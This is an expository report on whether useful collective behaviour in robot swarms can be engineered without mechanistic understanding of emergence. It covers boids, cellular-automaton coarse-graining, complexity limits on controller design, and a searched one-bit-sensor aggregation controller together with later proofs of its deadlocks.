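# Can useful collective behaviour be engineered without mechanistic understanding of emergence?

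## What the question asks and how to judge an answer

Collective behaviour is what a group does as a whole, such as flocking, gathering in one place or agreeing on a word. Engineers want to produce specific collective behaviours in swarms of robots and, more recently, in groups of AI agents, but they can only set what each member does and let the members interact. Researchers in robotics, software engineering and complex systems disagree about how much designers can achieve this way without a full explanation of how the members' actions produce the group's behaviour.

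A well-known early example comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, described a way to put a flock of birds on the screen without scripting every bird's path by hand, which is tedious work and leaves a result that is hard to edit. Each simulated bird, or "boid", follows three rules. In order of priority they are:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
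2. Match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Stay close to nearby flockmates.

Each rule yields a request to accelerate in some direction, and the requests can conflict. Reynolds at first took a weighted average of them. That worked in open air, but in front of a wall two requests could point in nearly opposite directions and cancel, so the boid kept flying at the wall. He then gave each boid a fixed amount of acceleration and allotted it to the rules in order of priority, so in an emergency the boid dodges first and returns to the flock later. Limiting each boid's response to its nearby surroundings mattered just as much. In an earlier version every boid steered for the centre of the whole flock, and a widely scattered flock would converge on that point all at once. With only local responses, the motion looks right. Boids released near one another soon head the same way at the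 same speed, turn together, merge with other flocks and divide to pass an obstacle.

None of the three rules mentions dividing around an obstacle. Emergence here means the appearance of group behaviour that results from the members' interactions and is not stated in any member's rules. Vega and Nowzari (2025) found no consensus on a definition in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*. Many writers tie emergence to an observer's surprise, but that would settle the engineer's question by definition, since a behaviour would stop being emergent as soon as someone predicted it. A definition based on rules and interactions avoids this problem. It also leaves aside the stronger philosophical claim that some wholes cannot be reduced to their parts.

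Reynolds started with rules and got a flock, but an engineer usually has to start with a desired group behaviour and find rules that will produce it. Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence* (2006), compared this with a problem in fractal geometry. A computer can easily draw a fractal fern from a few short formulas, but finding the formulas for a given picture is so hard that one procedure, mockingly called the "graduate student algorithm", is to leave a student alone with a computer until they find them.

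Different mechanisms can also produce the same wanted behaviour. Vega and Nowzari describe six evenly spaced objects circling a common centre. The objects might be parts of one turning wheel, or a current might be carrying them round. They might be robots that each turn one way while they see another robot ahead and the other way while they don't. They might also be robots that each run a controller (the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does) written specifically to keep the robot in its place on a circle around a known target. An observer who sees only the positions cannot tell which of these mechanisms is at work.

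### The agent and the interaction

Explaining a group's behaviour requires an account of the agent, which covers why an individual member acts as it does, and an account of the interaction, which covers how the members' actions combine to produce the group's behaviour. In this report, mechanistic understanding means having both accounts in enough detail to derive the group's behaviour from them.

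A designer can understand how each member of a group works without knowing how the group will behave, or can predict the group's behaviour without knowing why its members act as they do. Road traffic, which Reynolds listed among flock-like motions, illustrates both cases. Engineers who program a cruise control to keep its distance from the car ahead can say exactly why any one car brakes, but they may have no idea whether a thousand such cars in a row will flow smoothly or bunch up into stop-and-go waves. A highway authority dealing with human drivers cannot say why a particular driver brakes as hard as she does, but it can measure how drivers brake at a given gap and speed. If they tend to react late and a little too hard, the authority can work out that a tap on the brakes will grow as it passes back along the line, until somebody far behind comes to a halt. This prediction holds as long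 as drivers respond as measured, so the authority has to measure again on an icy road or with a different mix of drivers.

Like a carmaker, the designer of simple robots already has an account of the individual agent, because the designer wrote its rules. Nobody wrote down the rules by which a large language model chooses its next action. The designer of a group of such models therefore starts without an account of either the agent or how the group's behaviour arises from its agents, and must decide which to pursue.

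### Building, predicting and failing rarely

Someone can build a behaviour without being able to predict it. Reynolds wrote all of his flocking model, and it was deterministic once the starting positions were set, yet he reported that part of its charm was "not knowing how a simulation is going to proceed". This unpredictability was less welcome near deadlines. When he needed a flock to enter and leave the picture at given seconds, he added a rule to fly towards a target and moved the target from outside the model, rather than trying to derive the timing from the three original rules.

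Animators can accept this because they can rerun a scene and keep the best take, but engineers who fly real drones by related rules cannot. It therefore matters to these engineers what kind of prediction is possible. Fromm expects that designers of complex systems can learn to foresee which kinds of event will occur, though not exactly when or where. He compares this to weather forecasting, which works for tomorrow and, roughly, for the season, but not well for the time between.

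A few dozen runs are often enough to estimate a swarm's average performance, but showing that it rarely fails takes many more. If each run has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. Three hundred runs without a failure are therefore fair evidence that the swarm fails less than once in a hundred runs. Supporting a claim of less than once in ten thousand takes about thirty thousand runs without a failure, all under the conditions that the swarm will meet in use.

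An explanation can sometimes reveal a failure that test runs would miss. Animators before Reynolds had kept simulated birds away from obstacles with a repelling force field. Reynolds pointed out that a boid flying exactly against the direction of the field gets no sideways push, so it slows down but does not turn. Random trials would hardly ever produce that exact approach, but the failure is easy to see from the geometry. His own program included such a field, which works in undemanding situations, but also a more robust rule that steers for a point just beyond the obstacle's edge.

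### Whether understanding must come first

Fromm holds that nobody can master the engineering of a complex system without understanding it. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of elements, states and rules, so a designer who relies on trial and error alone soon gets lost. Fromm proposes applying the ordinary scientific method to an artificial world. The designer guesses at local rules, predicts what the group will do, simulates it, compares the result with the prediction, and revises the guess. One of his examples is Edgar Codd's self-reproducing cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. Codd chose some elementary behaviours as sub-goals, defined the rule piece by piece to obtain them, ran each version on a computer, and backtracked when a piece had bad consequences.

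For Fromm, then, understanding grows during the building and need not be complete before it starts. He also admits that his method is informal, depends on the designer's creativity and may find nothing. Where it reaches its limits, he would use evolutionary algorithms, which vary candidate designs and keep the better ones, although the designer may then be unable to explain why the winning design works. If search can produce a working group without that understanding, then understanding is not necessary to build one, and the thesis can apply only to prediction, repair and control.

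Sayama (2013), in *Guiding Designs of Self-Organizing Swarms*, argues that mathematics can connect the behaviour of members to that of the group only in favourable cases, where the members are much alike, their interactions tolerate approximation or the resulting patterns are regular. Outside those cases, he sees running a set of rules as the only general way to learn what it produces, and evolving rules as the only general way to find ones that produce a wanted result. Evolving rules is a form of black-box search, which means trying many designs and keeping those that score best, without asking why they work. Sayama acknowledges that this yields no understanding of how the two levels connect, but he cites living things as evidence that it can succeed, since blind selection gave them machinery far more intricate than any engineer's. Bar-Yam (2005), in *About Engineering Complex Systems*,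 similarly argues that planning large engineering projects by dividing them into parts has limits, because the components depend on one another and the design teams must keep each other informed, and that strategies modelled on evolution or on markets should often replace it.

Sayama applied the method to swarms of particles that follow rules adapted from Reynolds's. A swarm can contain several types of particle, each with its own eight settings for speed, range of perception, strength of attraction and so on. A swarm of four types has thirty-two settings, and their effects interact too much for anyone to choose them sensibly by hand. Instead, the user watches several swarms on a screen and breeds new ones from those that look promising. In one experiment, twenty-one students in teams of three had ten minutes to design an "interesting" swarm, and the whole group then rated every design for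 how "cool" it was. Teams that could mix, mutate, copy and delete swarms at will earned higher ratings than teams that could only pick favourites from each generation.

Nobody in the room needed an explanation of the interaction. But the students' task was to make something that looked good, which people can judge at a glance, and a poor design did no harm. Automatic search needs an explicit score instead. Sayama identifies this as the weakness of the approach, because designers tend to score what is easy to measure, such as the distance a robot travelled, while the property they want may be qualitative or not yet clear even to them.

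Edmonds and Bryson prove in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (2004) that no general procedure lets a designer skip both the science and the search by deriving the members' program from a precise statement of what the group should do. Their proof relies on Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. For programs and inputs numbered up to some *n*, the answers fit in a finite table, so for every *n* there is a correct program that looks them up. If a procedure could turn any specification into a program that meets it, one could answer any halting question by picking an *n* large enough to cover it, having the procedure produce the table for that *n*, and reading off the answer. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there is no such procedure. There is also no procedure that can check every program against every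 specification, because one could then generate every possible table of the right size and check each until one passed.

The limit applies even to groups of very simple agents. Edmonds and Bryson prove that agents that only pass tokens to each other and test whether a store is empty can together carry out any computation. But the limit concerns all specifications at once, so it doesn't rule out proving that one particular algorithm works for one particular kind of robot. Edmonds and Bryson accept that formal specification works well in simple, static, analysable situations.

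They replace it with experiment. They treat the intended behaviour of a system as a hypothesis, which is probably false if the system is complex. In their view, programmers should publish code with testable claims about what it does, and report the range of conditions they tried and the number of runs. Others can then rely on the code within that range, but must run their own tests outside it. This gives engineers a defensible way to use a group whose behaviour nobody can explain.

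Swarm engineers are less concerned with whether understanding is necessary than with having a procedure at all. *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, 2005) tried to apply to swarms the analysis, design and test processes that engineers use to assure safety-critical systems. *Swarm robotics*, a 2013 review by Brambilla and colleagues, sets the discipline the goal of well-founded methods for every stage of a swarm's life, from modelling and design through verification to maintenance. In practice, however, the usual method was what *Property-driven design for swarm robotics* (Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues, 2012) calls "code-and-fix": the developer writes a behaviour for the single robot, watches the group, and changes the code until the group does what it should. The paper objects that this can take very long and depends entirely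 on the developer's ingenuity, and it proposes a top-down method instead. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* traces the difficulty to self-organisation, which gives swarms their appealing robustness and ability to grow but which engineers have rarely used.

Everyone in this dispute runs tests, but they disagree about how much a tested but unexplained design is worth once conditions differ from those of the test. Edmonds and Bryson would not trust the design until someone has tested it again under the new conditions, and a designer who relies on search can then search again too. Fromm's position implies that only a designer who understands the group can predict what will change, and the swarm engineers want some assurance of this kind before the robots leave the laboratory.

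### Four questions for any case

Actual cases are a better guide here than general argument, provided that one asks the same things of each.

1. What did the designers understand before they built the group? The two accounts need separate answers. A swarm whose designers derived its behaviour beforehand is no evidence that one can do without a derivation, however simple its robots are.

2. What did they predict? A forecast may concern the kind of behaviour, its average quality or its rare failures, and success at one of these does not carry over to the others. It also matters whether the forecast came before the result. A formula that someone fitted to past runs has yet to predict anything.

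3. What happened when the group's size, its setting or the ability of its members changed? Reynolds observed that natural flocks never seem to become full, and that herring migrate in schools of millions, whereas the computing work for his simulated flock grew with the square of its numbers. A change in the members themselves is harder on the designer than a change in their number, because it can make both accounts out of date at once.

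4. What did a later explanation add? Sometimes it only confirms what the builders already relied on, and then they lost little by going ahead without it. If it exposes a failure that no test had found, or lets designers move to new conditions without starting the search afresh, they had been paying for its absence.

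## Cellular automata: unpredictable in detail, sometimes predictable in outline

John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced cellular automata in the 1940s to simulate self-reproduction. These are grids, like Codd's, whose cells all update together by one local rule. They are a good test of the claim that nobody can predict emergence, because the designer knows everything about the cells. Each cell has only a few possible states, nothing outside the grid disturbs it, and its whole rule fits on one line. If the grid's behaviour is still unpredictable, ignorance about the cells cannot be the reason.

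In the simplest cellular automata, the cells form a row and each holds a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, so a rule consists of eight next values, one for each combination, and there are 2⁸ = 256 of these "elementary" rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight values as a binary number.

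| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under rule 184 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next value under rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic. If 1 is a car and 0 is a stretch of empty road, a car moves one cell to the right when that cell is empty and otherwise waits. Suppose four cars are queuing, a fifth is a little way ahead, and the road beyond both ends is empty. At the first step only the front car of the queue and the fifth car can move. Four steps look like this:

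```
start    1111001000
step 1   1110100100
step 2   1101010010
step 3   1010101001
step 4   0101010100
```

The queue clears from the front, as it would at a green light, and by step 4 the leading car has driven off the right-hand end.

### Why knowing the rule may not help

Rule 184's effect on a queue is easy to predict without a computer, but rule 110 is much harder to predict. It produces several kinds of small pattern that travel across a regular background and interact when they meet. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that these patterns could carry out any computation, and a formal proof followed almost two decades later (Artime and De Domenico, 2022, *From the origin of life to pandemics*). Questions about rule 110's long-run behaviour, such as whether a given row will ever die out, are therefore as hard as Turing's halting problem, and no algorithm can answer all of them.

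Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method of finding its state after *t* steps is much quicker than running all *t* steps. He hypothesised from numerical experiments that most automata with complex-looking behaviour are irreducible. He also suggested that such systems are common in nature, which would explain why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define emergence in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a state of the whole weakly emergent if it can be derived from the members' rules and the starting conditions, but only by simulation. The dissolving queue would not qualify, even though none of the cars' rules refer to queues.

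If a designer's group is irreducible in this sense, even a designer who knows all its rules has to simulate it step by step to work out what it will do, so an explanation cannot replace a test run. A computer may run the simulation faster than real robots can move, but a thousand safe steps do not guarantee that the next one is safe. Each starting arrangement also needs its own run, and a row of forty cells has about a trillion possible arrangements.

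### Coarse-graining

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld accept that irreducible systems exist but deny that they are unpredictable in every useful sense. They point out that the argument that these systems are unpredictable assumes forecasts must be perfectly precise. Physicists rarely need such precision, and can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

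They therefore looked for coarse-grainings, which are simpler rules that blocks of cells obey. The procedure has three steps.

1. Choose a block size *N*. Use the original rule to work out what happens to a block over *N* steps, for every possible content of that block and its two neighbours. With blocks of two cells this means running 64 different rows of six cells.
2. Choose a set of labels for the blocks, so that several block patterns share one label. Information is lost at this point.
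3. Check that the labels alone determine what happens next. Whenever two trios of neighbouring blocks have the same labels, their middle blocks must also end up with the same label. A single exception rules out this choice, and one has to try other labels or another block size.

If the labels pass the test, they follow a simpler rule of their own. Running the original automaton and then labelling the blocks gives exactly the same result as labelling the blocks first and then running the simpler rule, for every starting row and any length of time.

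Rule 184 passes with blocks of two cells, each labelled by the number of cars it holds. Every two steps, one car moves from a block to the next if the first block has a car and the next one is not full. The block rule turns the row above from 2 2 0 1 0 into 2 1 1 0 1 after two steps and 1 1 1 1 0 after four. Counting the cars in the full rows gives the same numbers. The labels show where the jams are, but not which half of a block a particular car is in.

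Rule 146 is a harder test, because its behaviour looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of three cells and labelled a block 1 only if all three cells were 1. These labels obey rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1, so any solid stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends at a constant rate. One can therefore predict immediately that a solid stretch of thirty 1s, lined up with the blocks, will be gone after fifteen steps, whatever the cells around it do.

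Coarse-graining can discard two kinds of information. Some differences between block patterns die out after a few steps, so merging those patterns loses nothing that matters in the long run. Other differences spread without limit through the original system but never affect the labels. The step from rule 146 to rule 128 ignores these differences, and a complex rule can reduce to a simple one only by ignoring them. A designer who relies on a coarse-grained forecast has to be sure that the task does not depend on the discarded detail. For example, if two robots collide whenever they stand in adjacent cells, a correct forecast of how many robots are in each block will not reveal every collision.

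Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The sixteen exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants produced by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. Rule 154 has simple behaviour, so complexity alone does not explain the failures. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspected that limited computing power was the cause, since the number of possible labellings grows too fast to try them all.

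The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts any labelling that passes the check, however little it simplifies. For rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld could reduce the 64 patterns of a six-cell block only to 63 labels, and with blocks of twelve cells they could eliminate only 1,131 of 4,096 patterns. These mergers discard only differences that die out, so the resulting rules are as complex as rule 110 itself. They did find one predictable reduction, which uses the fact that under rule 110 the pattern 01010 can occur only in the starting row. If that pattern is labelled 1 and every other block of five cells 0, all the labels are 0 from the next coarse step onwards. This forecast is exact, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial.

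Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a fourteen-state automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can imitate every other cellular automaton. Its construction leaves part of the rule unspecified. When they had cells keep their present value in the unspecified cases, blocks of two cells followed a four-state rule under which nothing ever changes. The block states identify three kinds of lasting structure, which can be forecast indefinitely even though no algorithm can forecast everything else the automaton does.

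Israeli and Goldenfeld also give a reason to expect simplicity at large scales. The table for blocks of four cells has 4,096 entries of four bits each, but the eight bits of the original rule generate all of it, so it must be full of regularities. In their numerical experiments, the share of random rule tables with a valid labelling approached 100 per cent as they made the tables more regular. They did not prove that this holds in general, and a valid labelling may not describe anything an engineer cares about. But their test is stricter than most engineers need, because it excludes all approximate descriptions, including those of mean-field theory, which predicts a population's behaviour by treating each member as responding to the average state around it.

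### From a wanted behaviour back to the rules

Unlike coarse-graining, which starts from a known rule, engineering starts from a task. Edmonds and Bryson proved that no procedure can derive a program from every possible specification. The computer scientists Todd Wareham and Andrew Vardy asked how hard design remains in a world small and orderly enough for a computer to always find the answer eventually.

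Wareham and Vardy (2017), in *Putting it together*, consider robots that must build a given structure in a given place on a finite grid. Each robot has a controller with a fixed number of internal states, can sense the types of squares within a certain distance, moves one square at a time and can change the type of a square. Sensors and motors never fail, and the controllers involve no chance. Wareham and Vardy call design tractable if some algorithm always finds a working controller, or reports that there is none, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They proved that no such algorithm exists if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. The result holds even when the robots must complete their task quickly.

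Wareham and Vardy (2022), in *Environmental Sensing Options for Robot Teams*, describe a later version of the proof that needs only one robot, with a single internal state, that senses only the square it stands on. The proof uses a known hard problem: given a network, choose *k* nodes so that every other node is linked to at least one of them. The grid has a column for each node, containing symbols for that node and its neighbours. The robot has room for only *k* rules of the form "on this symbol, move east", so choosing its rules amounts to choosing *k* nodes. It can cross every column and reach the building site only if those nodes solve the network problem. A fast way to design controllers would therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

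The difficulty comes from having to fit a few rules to any possible environment, including one deliberately made difficult. Interaction plays no part, since the proof involves only one robot. The result also applies to more realistic models with noisy sensors or larger teams, because they include the simple case, although particular problems within them may be easy.

Random search does not remove the difficulty either. Wareham and Vardy show that, if another widely believed conjecture is true, no fast probabilistic algorithm can be right at least two-thirds of the time on every input. They apply this result to evolutionary methods like the one Sayama recommends. *Viable Algorithmic Options for Designing Reactive Robot Swarms* (2018) extends the result to some of the simplest controllers engineers have used, which do no computation, and *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks*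 (2022) shows that finding approximate solutions is mostly intractable too. Like Edmonds and Bryson's proof, these theorems concern all tasks at once, so a search may still do well on the one its user cares about.

Some restrictions do make design tractable:

- For robots that move in step, an efficient algorithm exists when the number of internal states, the number of squares and the number of square types are all small.
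- It is also enough to have few internal states and a small library of ready-made rules from which to assemble the controller.
- If the designer only has to pick complete controllers from a library, the problem is easy when all robots share the same one, but intractable again once the team may mix different controllers.

In each of these cases the algorithm is a black-box search, and it is fast because there are few enough candidates to try them all. With a shared controller, for instance, the designer can simulate every entry in the library and keep one that completes the task in the time allowed.

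### Choosing the scale at which causes work

Another line of research treats emergence as something to engineer. In the theory of causal emergence, grouping a system's states can make the links between causes and effects more reliable than in the detailed description. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, uses a thermostat as an example. The exact positions of all the particles in a room would predict the thermostat's reading, but many other arrangements would produce the same reading, so the temperature is the better causal explanation.

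The theory applies to a system described by a table giving the probability that each state leads to each other state. A description's score is its determinism minus its degeneracy. Determinism is high when a state reliably leads to one next state, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same one. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, compute this score for every grouping of the states and keep those that score higher than all the finer groupings beneath them. One six-state system scores 0.63 in full detail. Sorting its states into suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, while a poorly chosen grouping lowers it to 0.13.

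Jansma and Hoel report that they can then design systems in which only a single chosen grouping adds anything, and they claim to control emergence with "pinpoint precision". The systems they work through grouping by grouping have five, six or eight states. Three cells of an elementary automaton already have eight joint states, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Ten robots with two states each have 1,024 joint states, so for larger systems the method has to sample groupings instead of checking them all. The method also assumes that the designer knows every transition probability in advance, which amounts to complete accounts of the agent and the interaction. It produces a system whose causes work most reliably at a chosen scale, which is different from a group that gathers, builds or flocks on request.

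### What an engineer can hope for

These results rule out a fast method for turning any task into working rules. For irreducible systems, they also rule out an exact long-range forecast that takes much less computation than simulation. They do not prevent anyone from designing or predicting a particular group. An engineer, unlike a physicist, can choose the rules and reject those that have no useful coarse description. If the task is coarse, such as keeping traffic moving, a block rule like the one for rule 184 covers every starting row of any length, which no finite number of test runs could do. Someone still has to find the right labels and check them again whenever the members' rule changes. If a controller has only a few settings, the engineer may be able to try every combination instead of doing this analysis.

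## Gathering robots with a one-bit sensor: found by search, explained later

Swarm robots often have to gather in one place, which engineers call aggregation, before they can do anything else together. Simple robots tend to fail at this by settling into several clusters. Gauci, Chen and colleagues solved the problem (*Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, 2014) with robots so limited that a computer could test a fine grid covering the whole range of their possible controllers.

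Each robot is a disc on two wheels with one sensor, which points straight ahead. The sensor reads 1 if another robot is in its line of sight and 0 if not, and it does not measure distance. The robot has no memory, so its wheel speeds depend only on the current reading. Every possible controller is therefore a set of four numbers: a left and a right wheel speed for each of the two readings, on a scale from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards). The robot does no arithmetic. Gauci and colleagues had in mind future robots too small to carry a processor.

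### Searching over four numbers

Gauci and colleagues first proved that no such controller can guarantee gathering if the sensor has a limited range. Any pair of wheel speeds makes a robot stand still, spin on the spot, drive forwards or drive backwards, in a line or a curve. The controller sets one of these four motions for each of the two sensor readings, so there are sixteen kinds of controller. For each kind, they found a starting arrangement from which the robots fail to gather. For example, two robots that reverse along a curve whenever they see nothing can start at the limit of their range, facing so that neither ever sees the other. They therefore gave the simulated sensors unlimited range for the search.

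Each of the four numbers could take 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 194,481 controllers. A computer simulated each controller 100 times. Each run lasted three simulated minutes and began with ten robots scattered at random over a square about three metres wide. At each time step, the program calculated the robots' dispersion, which is the sum of their squared distances from the group's centre, scaled by the size of a robot. To score a run, it multiplied each dispersion value by the time elapsed and added up the results, so a low total meant that the robots had gathered quickly and tightly.

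The winning controller was (−0.7, −1, 1, −1). On the e-puck, a small research robot 7.4 centimetres wide, it has these effects:

| Sensor reading | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no robot in sight) | −0.7 | −1 | Backs clockwise round a circle of radius 14.45 cm, taking about 8 seconds a lap |
| 1 (robot in sight) | 1 | −1 | Spins clockwise on the spot, at about 1.25 seconds a turn |

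The robot never drives towards another robot. Driving straight at whatever is in view scored worse in the search, although it seems the obvious way to gather. Gauci and colleagues took this as a sign that collective behaviour is hard to design by hand.

### Tests with up to a thousand robots

The controller also worked in groups far larger than the ten robots used in the search. In 100 simulated runs with 100 robots, every run ended in a single cluster, and the slowest took 663 seconds. Gauci and colleagues then ran 100 simulations for each group size from 100 to 1,000, in steps of 100, and again every run ended in one cluster. The average time followed a fitted rule, a formula fitted to past results that predicts outcomes without explaining them. By this rule, *n* robots need about 5.34 × *n*^0.88 seconds, which is roughly 39 minutes for a thousand robots.

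They also ran the controller, unchanged, on forty real e-pucks, using one column of pixels from each robot's camera as the sensor. Designs often perform worse on real robots than in simulation, but there is little to get wrong in simulating a one-bit sensor. The robots started from random positions in an arena of 4 by 2.25 metres and had fifteen minutes to gather. In 27 of 30 trials, all forty formed one cluster. In two trials one robot was left out, and in the other the robots were still in two clusters of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes after the experimenters restarted the robots. On average, the largest cluster held 98.6 per cent of the robots.

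The real sensors were reliable only up to about 1.5 metres, or about a third of the arena's diagonal, so the proof about limited range applied to them. The limited range did no visible harm, however. In simulation with 100 robots, cutting the range to 30 per cent of the greatest possible starting distance made almost no difference, although at 10 per cent the robots ended up nearly as scattered as they had begun.

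### Nine robots would have been too few

The success depended on the number of robots used in the search. In his doctoral thesis, *Swarm Robotic Systems with Minimal Information Processing*, Gauci (2014) ran the whole search nine times, once for each group size from two to ten robots, and tried each winning controller on 100 robots. Only the controller from the ten-robot search gathered them. Those from the searches with two to eight robots spread them into large, almost perfect rings, far more dispersed than at the start. The controller from the nine-robot search produced a rougher ring and usually increased the dispersion too.

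The controllers that performed best in the smaller groups do roughly what a human designer might have tried. Each robot turns in a tight circle until another robot comes into view, then drives forwards along a wider curve.

Gauci traced the rings to a "loophole" in the score. In a small group, a ring is not much more dispersed than a compact cluster, so a controller that forms a ring quickly can beat one that forms a cluster slowly. This advantage disappears as the group grows, because the radius of a ring with constant spacing grows in proportion to the number of robots, while that of a compact cluster grows only with the square root. When Gauci repeated the search with 25 robots, the best controller differed from the one found with ten robots by 0.1 in a single wheel speed.

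The loophole is an example of the weakness that Sayama sees in automatic scoring. The scores from the nine-robot search did not reveal it. Gauci found it by running the controllers on a larger group and looking at the result, and a simple geometrical argument then explained it. To repair the search, he had to know what kind of arrangement the score favoured, but he did not need a full account of the interaction.

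### How one robot approaches another

Gauci and colleagues could explain the winning controller in the simplest case, where one robot moves and the other stands still. The moving robot backs round a circle whose centre lies to its left. When the stationary robot comes into view, the moving one spins clockwise until it loses sight of it, which moves the circle's centre towards the stationary robot. The moving robot then backs round its new circle, sees the other again after slightly less than a lap, and spins again, bringing the centre closer still.

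Let *R* be the radius of the circle, *r* the radius of the stationary robot, and *d* the distance from that robot to the centre of the circle. The geometry gives the distance after one such correction:

*d*′ = √(*d*² − 4*Rr*)

Each correction therefore reduces the square of the distance by the same amount, about 214 square centimetres for e-pucks. From 50 centimetres, ten corrections are enough to bring the robots within reach of each other. Each correction takes at most one lap, so the robot arrives within about 84 seconds. From one metre, it may need 45 corrections and more than six minutes. The formula also applies to a robot approaching a round, stationary cluster, where each correction is larger because *r* is larger.

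When both robots move, the equations have no neat solution, so Gauci and colleagues worked through the worst case numerically. They concluded that two robots always gather. In their theorem, two robots have gathered once their circles are close enough for a collision to be possible, which is a weaker condition than touching.

Gauci and colleagues had no proof that three or more robots would gather. In the trials, small clusters formed quickly, and then whole clusters moved slowly towards each other. They compared this to convection. Robots that cannot see another cluster from their place on the edge move round to a place where they can, and as this repeats, the whole cluster moves. This describes the mechanism, but nobody can derive from it when, or whether, a group will gather.

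### Four robots that never gather

Seven years later, Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021) set out to prove that the controller gathers any number of robots. *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* instead proves that, for every group of more than three, there is a starting arrangement from which the robots never gather, provided that they move exactly as instructed.

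The simplest such arrangement has four robots in two pairs, side by side with a gap between them. In each pair, the robots stand back to back and touching, and seen from above, one faces up the page and the other faces down. All four sensors point at empty floor and read 0, so all four robots reverse. Each pushes straight back against its partner with equal force, so none of them moves. Their views therefore never change, and the readings stay at 0 for ever.

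Adding more pairs alongside these makes any larger even number. For an odd number, three of the robots stand with their backs together, facing outwards in three directions. In the published proof, the gap between pairs is only half a robot's width, and Gauci and colleagues would still have counted robots that close as one cluster. But the argument also works if the pairs are a metre apart, since no robot is looking sideways.

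The deadlock affects every controller that makes a robot reverse clockwise when it sees nothing, so changing the speeds slightly does not prevent it. But real e-pucks do not get stuck this way, because their wheels slip and their pushes are never perfectly balanced, so one robot soon slides past the other.

Daymude and colleagues tested this by adding errors to simulated groups of 10 to 100 robots. Small random pushes hardly slowed the gathering, but large ones kept many groups from finishing within the five minutes allowed. The swarms still gathered when sensors gave the wrong reading up to about 5 per cent of the time, though they took longer as errors became more frequent. Gauci and colleagues had reported much greater tolerance of sensor errors. Their 100 robots still gathered well when the rates of missing a robot and of detecting one that wasn't there added up to nearly 60 per cent.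 But they had allowed thirty minutes, so moderate errors may mostly slow the robots down.

To separate the effect of errors from that of physical slipping, Daymude and colleagues also moved robots step by step on a triangular grid, where nothing can slip. Deadlocks were common on the grid, and the robots relied on errors to escape them. Groups of 50 to 200 gathered fastest and most reliably when a robot misread its sensor between 10 and 25 per cent of the time. They stayed stuck for long periods when errors were very rare, and wandered almost at random when the error rate was well above that range.

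The roboticist Aaron Becker had conjectured that robots starting in a symmetrical ring would circle each other for ever instead of gathering. In simulation, such groups did oscillate, but they always came close to the tightest possible packing and stayed there, although very small groups kept touching and moving apart.

### Failures that random starts can reach

*Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (2025) proves that robots can drive into a deadlock by themselves, without anyone placing them with perfect accuracy. Two robots that approach each other along their circles can collide and block each other, even if their starting positions shift slightly. Other pairs can do the same in places where no pair ever sees another. For any even number of robots from four upwards, a random start in a large enough area therefore has some chance of never leading to a single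 cluster.

The proof assumes that wheels never slip and motors make no errors. The chance of failure it guarantees is also minute for a large group, because it is a small number raised to the power of the number of robots. The 2014 simulations could easily have missed a failure this rare. A thousand runs without a failure give fair evidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand.

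The same paper proves that every controller of this kind fails for some number of robots, so no other choice of the four numbers would have solved the problem. One failing arrangement in the paper is a closed ring of robots with another robot trapped inside. If the ring robots all face outwards, the 2014 controller makes them reverse towards the middle and jam against their neighbours.

Slipping and motor errors free two robots standing back to back, but they do not reliably break up these rings. The researchers used a slightly amended version of the 2014 controller to simulate rings of 6 to 11 robots with one more in the middle. They shifted every robot a little from its ideal place, varied the wheel speeds at random and allowed different amounts of slipping. Under every condition, some runs failed to end in a single cluster, and success generally became rarer as the ring grew. The researchers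 chose these starts to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how often a scattered group would end up this way.

Even the explanation for two robots was faulty. *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* disproves the 2014 theorem and reports that, in simulations with two robots, the controller failed from 4.24 per cent of 10,000 random starts. Some pairs fell into a repeating motion, and others had not gathered after 5,000 seconds. The paper offers a different controller, with a new proof for two robots, which succeeded from all 10,000 starts.

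### What the builders gained by not waiting

Gauci and colleagues built a swarm that worked, although they could fully describe each robot but explain almost nothing about how the robots interacted. They did not wait for a proof that the method works for any number of robots, and no such proof exists. Someone who wants forty e-pucks to gather from random positions can still rely on their trials, and the later theorems give little reason to expect a different result.

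Trying every controller was practical largely because the robots could do so little. For a related task, in which robots push objects together, Gauci used a sensor that could tell robots, objects and background apart. With three possible readings, a controller must specify six wheel speeds, and the same grid would contain about 86 million controllers. He switched to an evolutionary algorithm, which does not try every candidate and so cannot guarantee finding the best one. Other researchers have used automatic design for robots with many more senses and actions.

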